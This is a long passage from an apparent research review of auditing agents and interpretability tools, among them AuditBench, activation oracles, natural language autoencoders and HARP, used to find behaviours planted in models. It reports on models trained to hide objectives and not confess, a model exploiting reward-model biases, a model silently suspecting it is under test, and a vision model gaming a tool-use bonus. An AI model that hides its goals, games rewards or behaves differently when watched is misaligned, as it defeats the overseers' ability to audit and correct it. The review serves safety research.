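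After three passes through the training data, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false positives. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. Haiku's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of Opus 4.6, although realism was not a separate training goal. Both realism scores look low, which could matter for a target that behaves better when a scenario looks like a test.

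### What the auditor learned

Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy to see how the auditors had changed. The best auditor had converged on controlled experiments. It varied the framing and the scenario, and treated the replies as data about the target's reasoning instead of pushing for a confession. AuditBench agents often lacked this skill, for example when they believed the false confessions that targets made under honesty steering.

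The skill also carried over to AuditBench's fine-tuned targets, which have been trained not to confess, even though Haiku used different scaffolding there (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent). Haiku had practised only on behaviours written in a system prompt, so its success on fine-tuned targets suggests it didn't simply learn to extract hidden instructions. The post gives no success rate for this transfer, so it is unclear how far the trained agent would exceed the original baseline of 35.5%.

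Rosu and Wang's post does not describe using interpretability tools in the training. Their result shows that a small model can learn to audit better, but not whether it can learn to use an autoencoder or an oracle better. Some of the skills it learned, such as testing a suspicion before reporting it, should help with any evidence. But the training also raises the no-tool baseline, which leaves less room for tools to improve results.

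### Trained questioners and trained readers

Other researchers have trained models for single parts of an investigation. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour, such as a hallucination or a harmful response. Because the investigator sees many behaviours during training, it can propose varied prompts for a new one without starting the search from scratch. The non-profit lab Transluce has used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's agents write realistic prompts that draw specified behaviours out of open-weight models, and the results give a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs.

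Both kinds of investigator need someone to name the behaviour first. They could help late in an audit, when the agent has a suspicion and needs a prompt that would confirm it, but they don't help the agent form the suspicion.

Other projects train a model to read activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder compresses a model's activations into a small set of concepts, and a decoder predicts the upcoming text from them. The correct answers come from ordinary web text, so nobody has to label the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles, which are also trained to read activations, improve with larger and more varied training sets.

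*Introspection Adapters* describes a trained reader that learns directly from planted behaviours. The researchers made 682 models in eight categories, including some that mention tidal pools in any context and some that play down fire risks. They trained adapters on most of these categories to report each model's behaviour, then ran a second round of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. In tests with Qwen models, accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Larger readers may therefore provide some of the improvement that people hope to get from stronger investigators.

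The adapter reported 16 of the 52 biases planted in the Llama rebuild of the model that exploits reward models, compared with 2 that the model reported without it. But the adapter never reported the objective behind the biases. An investigator still has to recognise that the 16 biases have a common cause, and an agent could practise this on many sets of reports.

So far, though, researchers seem to have trained the questioner and the reader separately. Agents that use interpretability tools mostly rely on prompting. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, describes an interpretability agent that requires no training.

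### How training can teach an agent to avoid a tool

An agent that trains with its tools and is rewarded only for correct verdicts may stop using a tool before it has learned to interpret the output.

Suppose the agent makes one yes-or-no choice in each investigation and calls the tool with probability p. If its average reward is R₁ when it calls and R₀ when it doesn't, its expected reward is

J = p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₀

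The model does not store p itself. It computes a score θ, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so the gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)·D, where D = R₁ − R₀

Training moves θ in the direction of the gradient, so calls become more frequent when D is positive and less frequent when D is negative.

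For example, p could be 1/3, the share of AuditBench runs in which agents called the text-completion tool, and D could be −0.05, roughly the loss that Petri's summaries caused. The gradient would then be 1/3 × 2/3 × (−0.05), or about −0.011, so training would reduce the calls. This can happen even if the output contains excellent evidence, because D depends on how well the agent uses the output before it has learned to read it.

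The agent can learn to read the output only from runs in which it calls the tool. As p falls, it gets less practice, and the factor p(1 − p) also makes any recovery slower. Suppose the agent does learn to read the output, so that D becomes +0.05, but only after p has fallen to 1%. With a fixed step size, climbing from 1% to 10% then takes about nine times as many steps as climbing from 10% to a third. (Real training algorithms rescale rewards and cover many choices per run, which changes the speed. The direction still depends on whether calling pays.)

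An agent is right to drop a tool whose output only repeats what conversation shows, so a falling call rate does not always mean that training has failed. To find out whether this is why the rate fell, researchers would have to make the agent practise reading the tool's output for a while and then measure D again.

### The same problem in models that look at images

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer visual questions, using tools to zoom into an image and select frames from a video. They first taught it to use these tools from 7,500 worked examples, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The share of attempts that used a tool fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. The model was better at reasoning in text, and many questions didn't require a closer look.

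Su and colleagues prevented this by rewarding tool use with a bonus that shrinks as use increases. In the notation above, the bonus adds α·max(H − p, 0) to D, where H is a minimum call rate and α is the size of the incentive. If H = 0.3, α = 0.5 and D would otherwise stay at −0.05, the call rate stops falling at 20%, where the bonus cancels the loss, so the agent keeps getting practice. In their experiment, tool use fell at first, stayed level for about 150 steps, and rose once the model had learned to benefit from the tools. The final model scored 84.3% on a test of fine visual detail, compared with 81.1% without the bonus.

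The bonus didn't work for a version of the model whose worked examples contained no mistakes or corrections. This version kept calling the tools but ignored the results, even error messages, and answered from the text. It collected the bonus and the reward for correct answers without learning to use the tools.

More frequent tool calls are therefore a poor goal in themselves. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains, although tools could help early in training even when the final model rarely used them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involved a tool call. The bonus made calls more frequent both on questions the model could already answer and on those it couldn't. Rewarding only the final answer is also flawed because, as *The Illusion of Visual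 Tool-Use* (2026) points out, correct runs earn the same reward whether or not the tool contributed.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded correct handling of the tool directly. Their model could zoom, rotate, flip and draw, and one of their tests used document images that were often turned or mirrored. They compared several ways of combining the rewards:

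| Training | Score on turned documents |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 |
| Reward for answers | 62.6 |
| Reward for answers, plus a bonus for using tools | 71.1 |
| Rewards for answers and correct tool handling together | 58.1 |
| Reward for correct tool handling first, then for answers | 77.3 |

When training used both rewards from the start, the model often fell back on reasoning in text and did worse than with the answer reward alone. It scored best when it learned the tools first. The order mattered much less on tasks where the answer reward alone already worked well. On one set of questions about high-resolution images, the model trained in two stages scored 91.2, and the model trained with the answer reward alone scored 92.2.

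The choice of practice tasks also had a large effect. When the first stage included documents that were already upright, the model often picked the original image and ignored its own rotations. After Dong and colleagues removed these documents, the score rose from 67.1 to 79.4 and the number of calls per question fell from about seven to four.

### Applying the remedies to interpretability tools

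The simplest remedy is to require the tool call, for example by showing the agent the tool's output at the start of every practice run. The agent then can't abandon the tool, and it practises reading the output on every target. It doesn't learn when a call is worthwhile, so a second stage would have to make the call optional again. The agent might also ignore the output, as the image model ignored its error messages.

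Another remedy is to train the agent on targets it can rarely solve through conversation alone. If R₀ is zero, D can't be negative. But the tool must sometimes succeed, because if every run fails, they all earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing. A suitable target therefore has evidence in the tool's output but little in its conversation, like the one that opposes AI regulation. The activation oracle raised the number of successful runs on that target from 1 in 16 to 14 in 16, so D was about +0.81. In the calculation above, one such target would cancel the discouraging effect of about 16 ordinary ones.

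Static evaluations could help select these targets, since they show where the evidence is present. But an agent that practises only on such targets will learn to treat the tool as always informative. Its training should also include misleading output and output from targets with nothing hidden, for the same reason that Rosu and Wang used benign targets.

It is harder to reward an agent for reading activations correctly than for rotating documents correctly. Dong and colleagues knew the angle of every document because they had rotated the documents themselves. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model also know what the agent should conclude, but a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the agent drew it from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing text near the activation, and that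 oracles can sometimes answer from their own knowledge without using the activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

This would be a particular problem with targets like Rosu and Wang's. If the behaviour is written in the system prompt, an oracle might succeed by reconstructing the prompt. An agent that learned to rely on this would have no prompt to reconstruct when the behaviour had been trained into the target's weights. Practice with activation readings probably needs fine-tuned targets, which take more work to make. Researchers could also swap in another target's output in some runs. If the agent's interpretation stays the same after the swap, it isn't using the output and should get no reward for being right.

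### Learning the marks of artificial training

Fine-tuning a behaviour into a target model can leave traces that a real model would not have, and an agent trained on such targets will learn to find those traces if they lead to correct verdicts.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how strong the traces of narrow fine-tuning can be. The researchers ran random web text through 33 fine-tuned target models and the models they were fine-tuned from. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, translated it into words, and also used it to steer the targets. A GPT-5 agent that saw the results and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the targets, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the activation results identified it for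 39%.

The white-box tool gave the agent a very large improvement, and a weaker agent gained even more. But the text was unrelated to the planted behaviours, so the tool was detecting traces of the training data's subject, regardless of what the target was doing. The researchers found that ordinary chat training left almost no trace of this kind. They suspected that overfitting caused it, and in two of the three models they examined, removing the trace made the model better at predicting ordinary text. An agent trained with this tool could earn nearly full reward by reading the trace, then find nothing in a model whose fault came from broad training.

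Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data can make it harder to tell what a model was trained on, but it does not work dependably. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged better than a rough identification of the subject. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. In eight comparisons with an activation oracle, equal mixing made the habit clearly harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

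Other changes to the training method had much larger effects. The oracle revealed the habit in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a different base model on the outputs of such a model, the figure fell to 16.3%, although the habit was about as strong. The new model was trained on ordinary-looking replies rather than the original data, which may have been stylistically odd. An agent trained on targets made with one method could therefore look skilled but lose much of its advantage on targets that were given the same behaviour by another method.

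Artificial training can also make targets harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Pando's models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In the suite built by Szablewski and colleagues, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. An agent trained on damaged targets might therefore learn to distrust a tool that would work on undamaged models.

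The obvious precaution is to vary how the training targets are made and to test the agent on targets made with planting methods it has never seen. Rosu and Wang found that auditors trained against several families of target models used more varied strategies, but they don't report the effect of varying how behaviours were planted. *Introspection Adapters* describes removing explicit mentions of the planted rule from the training responses, adding examples in which the behaviour should not appear, and mixing in ordinary chat. The adapter then worked on AuditBench targets, whose makers had planted the behaviours in other ways.

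The adapter worked less well on behaviours already present in the model it was trained on. Normally, researchers train the adapter on copies of a clean model and add the hidden behaviour later through fine-tuning. Adapters trained this way reported two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses. When the researchers trained adapters on copies of a model that already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A developer auditing its own new model may well have no clean version to train on.

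## Redesigning the tools for agents

Researchers can also change the tool and keep the agent the same. If success then rises, the new tool may be presenting the same evidence in a form that takes less skill or effort to use, which reduces recoverable losses. Or it may be returning evidence that the old tool's output lacked.

### Letting a second model write the inputs

Sheshadri and colleagues built scaffolded versions of three of AuditBench's black-box tools, so each can be compared directly with the original. The agent gives the scaffolded tool a hint in plain English and asks for 20 or 100 inputs. A separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model as the investigator, writes them. For prefilling, each input consists of instructions for the target, a user's message and the first words of the target's reply. The tool runs all the inputs on the target, stops each response after 128 tokens,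 and returns the inputs and responses in pairs.

| Tool | Success when the agent writes the inputs | Success when a second model writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |

Chat alone succeeds in 35.5% of runs, so scaffolding raised the uplift over chat from about zero to between 16 and 23 points. Both versions used the same agent, the same targets and the same kind of access to them, and the second model was no more capable than the agent. The plain tools could therefore have produced this evidence too.

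The scaffolded tools used more computation. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excludes the text that the second model writes. If each input takes 50 tokens, an agent that wrote 100 inputs itself would use 5,000 tokens, a fifth of its limit. Some of the gain may come from this extra text rather than from better planning, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The target that gives nothing but praise to Anthropic researchers shows how many varied samples can help. The agent rarely identified this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

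On most demonstration-trained targets, though, scaffolding helped much less. Text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs on document-trained targets, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on demonstration-trained targets, close to chat's rate on the same targets. This is likely because models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to reproduce them when continuing raw text, and models trained on conversations have no such documents to reproduce.

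AuditBench has no scaffolded white-box tools, so it doesn't show whether scaffolding would help them as much. Such a tool might take the hint "cheating in code", have a second model write 100 programming tasks, and return the features that are active while the target solves them. The agent would then no longer be limited to the 50 fixed prompts. But it would have to interpret 100 lists of possibly poor feature labels, whereas one of 100 text continuations may describe the behaviour in a plain sentence.

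Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to improve such labels by giving an agent better tools. The usual automatic method is to show a language model texts that activate a feature and ask what they have in common. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of these labels for a small Gemma model and found 19 faulty. They then let Claude Haiku 4.5 test its own ideas about a feature, by writing sentences that should or shouldn't activate it and by strengthening the feature to see how Gemma's output changed. On 27 features, the agent's labels scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for the usual method.

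Labels by human experts scored only 67.6%, partly because the automatic scoring gives higher marks to short, simple labels than to careful ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well labels can score, since many features respond to a mixture of things that no single sentence covers. If they are right, a better interface to the same autoencoder would help only with its cleaner features.

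### Describing activations in prose

A tool can also describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two modified copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, takes in an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is close, the paragraphs must have carried much of the activation's content.

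Let h be the activation, z the text that the verbaliser writes about it, and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the attempt. To make the result easier to read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

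Training has two stages. An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this first stage, the share explained was 0.3 to 0.4.

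The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions in the same step. This doesn't require anyone to know what an activation means. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from its earlier style, since otherwise the two copies might develop a private code. The share explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

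To check that the descriptions relate to what the model does, the researchers edited one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

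### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on the Marks game's model, which exploits the supposed errors of reward models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the published game, and gave it different combinations of conversation, a sparse autoencoder, the natural language autoencoder and training-data search. The agent won a run if its report established that the target had learned that its odd behaviours were documented biases of reward models.

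Without training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. The tool therefore raised the win rate by at least nine percentage points, but at least 85% of the runs with it still failed. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool across the reply, and found descriptions of the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases.

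The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It returned features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. In earlier experiments on the same target (Bricken and colleagues, 2025), agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional study of reward-model biases, but failed with one trained without it.

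Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from this that the successful autoencoder may have been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. They also conclude that an autoencoder learns features only for concepts that come up often in its own training data, so it can miss an idea the target picked up from a few documents or pieced together from many. For their own test, they trained both tools on generic text that did not include the fictional study.

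The natural language autoencoder still had an advantage because its verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the study. When a description named the study, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. An auditor may not care which, as long as the answer is right, but the uncertainty makes the description weaker evidence that the activation contained the information.

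*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 models fine-tuned to play Taboo, each with moon, ship or snow as its secret word. The verbalisers came from the original models, before this fine-tuning, so they had no memory of the secret word. Their descriptions named it at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalisers couldn't have copied the word from the text, although they might sometimes have inferred it from a hint.

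The results also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned specific biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

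The tool also raised the win rate of agents that could search the data from every stage of the target's training. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data (the large body of text from the first stage), which contained the fictional study. These agents found the study almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the descriptions nearly distracted them.

The agents with less data did better. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. So the tool helped in that setting partly by making up for a bad search strategy, which a stronger agent might avoid.

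The tool helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen with its cause, because some descriptions contained the explanation. It didn't help them find many more of the target's individual behaviours.

### Unspoken suspicions and invented details

The same tool can detect things a model does not write. Anthropic used it in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the tool's descriptions showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though the model never said so. The figure was 26% on problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real conversations with users.

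Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counting the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Nobody can check the result against what the model believed. Many of the tests also look artificial, and a person might recognize them from the transcripts alone, so a difference between tests and real use could reflect how the text reads. A steering experiment is better evidence. When the researchers left the prompts unchanged and pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", the descriptions mentioned tests more often, including on benchmarks where the model's own output didn't mention tests.

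Fifty tokens is a small sample, but the tool is too slow to run on every token, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the sample often missed the passage where the model openly stated its suspicion, so the tool found less suspicion than reading the transcript did.

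*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Secret words became harder to find as the stretch grew, because descriptions mostly mentioned them at the start of the reply, while signs that a model knew it was making up a record became easier to find until the stretch was longer than the made-up passage. An agent using such a tool would therefore need some idea of what it was looking for before choosing how much text to average.

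Invented details are a more serious problem. In the couplet example, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that about 64% of claims about a text's general subject were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

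*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four verbalisers that Anthropic released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a judge who read only a description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For a text about a singer's stage name and real name, one verbaliser's output correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave three different invented names.

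This measure probably exaggerates the problem for audits. It would count a verbaliser's claim as unsupported even if the claim correctly named a motive that the target left out of the text. But an agent can't easily tell such a claim from an invented one. It can check claims about the text against the text, but the claims most useful to it are about things the text leaves out.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method encourages this. A good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. If everyone at a party calls one of the guests "the dentist", the phrase identifies the right person even if she is a vet. Consistent with this, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved in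 three models they trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected false claims to decrease during training, but found that they stayed roughly level.

Changing how a tool is trained can help. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, which made the tool's checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which would give an agent fewer false leads but also fewer specific ones.

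### Searching a store of activations

HARP, the agent in *Retrieval is Enough*, uses no trained reader. Its developers, Balasubramanian and Feizi, ran Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations, each with a snippet of the surrounding text. The agent runs on gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. It has to work out what a given activation represents without seeing the text it came from.

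Take an activation a, from which the researchers have subtracted the average activation. The agent searches the store for similar ones. For the search only, the tool removes the ten directions in which activations vary most, since these mostly reflect generic features of text and would bring up uninformative matches. If the rows of the matrix U are these directions, the search uses

Pa, where P = I − UᵀU

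The tool returns about ten stored activations with their snippets, and the agent looks for a common theme, such as music. It picks some activations that have the theme and some that don't, or uses zero for comparison if it finds no good contrast. From their averages, v₊ and v₋, it builds a direction of length 1:

u = (v₊ − v₋) / ‖v₊ − v₋‖

It then removes this direction from the original activation:

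a′ = a − (u·a)u

The product u·a measures how far the activation points in the music direction. If activations had only two numbers, with a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then u·a would be 3 and a′ would be (0, 4), with the music part removed and the rest unchanged.

The agent searches again with a′. If the new snippets are unrelated to music, it keeps the concept and looks for a theme in what remains. If they are still about music, it chooses different examples or removes several directions at once. In one illustration, the agent found song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits in a single activation.

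Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. On congressional bills and Wikipedia passages, HARP's lists of concepts covered the main ideas 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as the trained tools' lists. These are the scores on three other tasks:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling texts with a concept from close look-alikes (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
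| Naming a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Naming the gender that a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle scored highest on secret words, although the paper's abstract lists this as a task where HARP does better. Scoring was lenient for all three methods, since a related word such as "music" counted as correct for "song".

### Are trained tools lossy databases?

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that autoencoders and oracles behave like lossy databases. On this view, training compresses a fixed collection of activations and texts into a model, which loses whatever was rare in the collection. As evidence, they note that HARP came within seven points of the oracle on secret words with a single search. They also report that HARP at first did badly on the congressional bills because its store contained few legal documents. Adding a small set of other legal texts fixed this,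 whereas an autoencoder or oracle would have needed retraining.

However, the evidence is narrower than the claim, because HARP never searched the store for the look-alike and gender tasks. Instead, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept, such as "she" in place of "he", and used the difference between their activations as its direction. These results show that a simple direction can beat a trained tool when the target concept is known, but they provide no evidence about retrieval.

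Only the concept lists and the secret words are relevant to the claim, and there the methods being compared differed in several ways. HARP could take up to 25 steps to compile a list of concepts. A small model read the sparse autoencoder's labels only once, and the oracle often repeated itself. An agent that could question the oracle, remove what it had found and ask again might do better with the same oracle. The store also wasn't the data used to train the other tools. The autoencoder learned from around a billion activations, so the experiment can't show how much of its own training data the autoencoder lost. Balasubramanian and Feizi read the results as a lower limit on what retrieval can do, not as an upper limit on trained tools.

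In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder could find the reward-model concept only when its training data included the study. This supports the half of the idea that says it behaves like a database. But the natural language autoencoder sometimes named the study even though its training text never mentioned it, which counts against the other half. That knowledge came from the target, through either the activation or the verbaliser's starting weights, and not from a collection of examples. HARP could not have named a fictional study from a store of ordinary documents, though it might have found snippets about biased scoring.

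### Better presentation or new information

The advantage of AuditBench's scaffolded tools over the plain tools came almost entirely from presentation. It should therefore shrink as agents get better at writing varied inputs themselves, even if success rates with the scaffolded tools keep rising.

In the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain over the sparse autoencoder looks more like new information. The same agent used both tools, and both read the same layer, but only one returned text about reward-model biases. A brilliant agent might have guessed the common cause from the sparse autoencoder's list of features about chocolate and other oddities, but the list had no feature for that cause. Whether conversation could also have revealed this information depends on the agent. Sonnet 4.6 almost never got it by asking, but a better questioner might.

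HARP's gains could be of either kind, since snippets of real text are more specific than feature labels and repeated searches make better use of whatever the activation contains. Neither HARP nor its competitors were given the target's replies, so their scores don't measure uplift over conversation. This is a large omission in the secret-word game, where the replies are hints.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that the same information can be new to one reader but not to another. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its activations while it read the text, and tried 32 phrasings of the question. With almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions. Its activations evidently held information that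 it couldn't report when asked directly.

Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the same questions from the text alone, and did much better than Qwen had with the descriptions. An investigator as capable as Opus would have little use for the tool here, even though the tool had revealed something hidden. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that natural language autoencoders gave frontier agents no uplift in CHIVE. This conclusion applies less well to a secret fine-tuned into the target, because the text may then contain too little for even a strong reader to infer it.

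Bazzani and Mossing also redesigned the tool to read 28 layers instead of one and to include a summary of earlier positions in the text. The new version beat the original on most of their tests, so the original descriptions had been leaving out information that a better tool could supply. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but with further training the descriptions became worse at mentioning the methods behind mathematical answers, even as reconstruction kept improving. This may be because those methods contribute little to reproducing the activation, so training gradually replaces them with details that contribute more.

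Neither the redesign nor longer training improved results on one task. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and a judge had to decide from the descriptions whether the mark had caused the model's error. The judge needs to know what the model would have done without the mark. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information of this kind and that the existing descriptions already include what is there. If so, redesigning a tool that only reads activations would not give an agent the answer, and the agent would do better to remove the mark and run the model again.

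## What each outcome implies for which tools to build

A research group that wants better audits can build tools that extract more evidence, build wrappers that make existing tools easier to use, or train the investigator agents. A wrapper is scaffolding around a tool, such as a second model that writes the tool's test inputs. The best option depends on why current tools fail to help.

### If better agents can recover the losses

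If today's tools return good evidence but agents fail to use it, static evaluations remain a fair guide for developers, because they measure evidence that a later agent will use. They also take far less work than agent tests.

AuditBench's strong-evidence score would be a better guide than its other static score, the single-turn score, which would probably rise with a stronger reader even if the tool stayed the same.

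Developers should still correct the strong-evidence score in two ways. To count false alarms, they could run the tool on an ordinary Llama and have the judge look for the same 14 behaviours. They should also score the tool separately on targets where conversation usually fails, since evidence about the other targets rarely changes the result.

If this hypothesis is right, wrappers will soon lose their value, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest when they say that scaffolding may matter less for more capable agents. Training agents is a better investment, especially in skills they won't gain from general progress. Agents will probably become more persistent without special training, but few companies have a commercial reason to teach a model to interpret autoencoder features.

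### What a short-lived wrapper is worth

A wrapper can still be a good purchase if it pays for itself before agents catch up. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs 20 audits a month, and each extra success saves $3,000 of a human auditor's time. A wrapper costs $60,000 and at first raises the success rate by 20 points. Its uplift then falls in a straight line to zero over T months, as new agents learn to do the same work without it. The average uplift over that time is half the initial uplift, so

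total saving = 20 × $3,000 × 0.20 × T / 2 = $6,000 × T

A wrapper that is ready immediately recovers its cost if agents take ten months to catch up. If it takes d months to build, the developer misses the months in which it would have helped most, and the total saving falls to $12,000 × (T − d)² / 2T, where T is the number of months agents take to catch up. With a two-month build, agents would have to take nearly 14 months for the wrapper to break even.

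The same $60,000 could buy a more informative tool that current agents use badly, with an uplift of 2 points at first. If the losses are recoverable, its uplift might grow by a point a month. If they aren't, it stays at 2 points. These are the savings, before subtracting the cost and with no delay for building:

| Invented purchase | Saved after 12 months | Saved after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, agents catch up in 6 months | $36,000 | $36,000 |
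| Wrapper, agents catch up in 18 months | $96,000 | $108,000 |
| Informative tool, uplift grows | $57,600 | $201,600 |
| Informative tool, uplift stays flat | $14,400 | $28,800 |

The informative tool doesn't break even within one year, even if its uplift grows. Over two years, it breaks even on average if the chance of growth is at least 18%. A team that has to audit a model next month and a group planning two years ahead could therefore agree about the evidence and still choose different tools.

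The assumed growth is generous, since nobody appears to have measured an increase in a white-box tool's uplift from one generation of agents to the next. The assumed saving per success may be far too low, because a missed fault in a released model could cost much more than an auditor's time. A higher saving would make every purchase look better but wouldn't change which one is best.

### If the information is missing

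If a tool's output lacks the evidence, a stronger agent won't make the tool useful, and developers have to find out where the information was lost. Sometimes the problem is how they built the model that reads the activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues with two language models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They trained an activation oracle from each model. Each oracle under-reported the fixation of the model it was trained from but detected the other model's, and 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern.

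A better investigator would learn little by asking such an oracle more questions about its own fixation. The remedy is to add a second oracle trained from a different starting model, which might report the fixation. Developers can prepare for this by keeping copies of a model from several stages of its training, since they may not know when a fault appeared.

In other cases, the activations may not contain the answer in a readable form, and it is better to build tools for causal testing. Karvonen and colleagues, who found no uplift from three activation-reading tools in CHIVE, think auditors should treat causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence. Ideally, an auditor would check the claim by changing the prompt or the activations and observing what the model does. The researchers concede that it is often hard to design a change that isolates one cause. Developers could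 help by building tools that propose several edits, check that each one leaves the rest of the situation unchanged, and run them.

A tool for questions about motive should cover the tokens before the model acts. Auditors often read activations from after the action, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive. If an auditor finds the concept of concealment in activations from the end of a transcript, the model may only be representing what it has just done.

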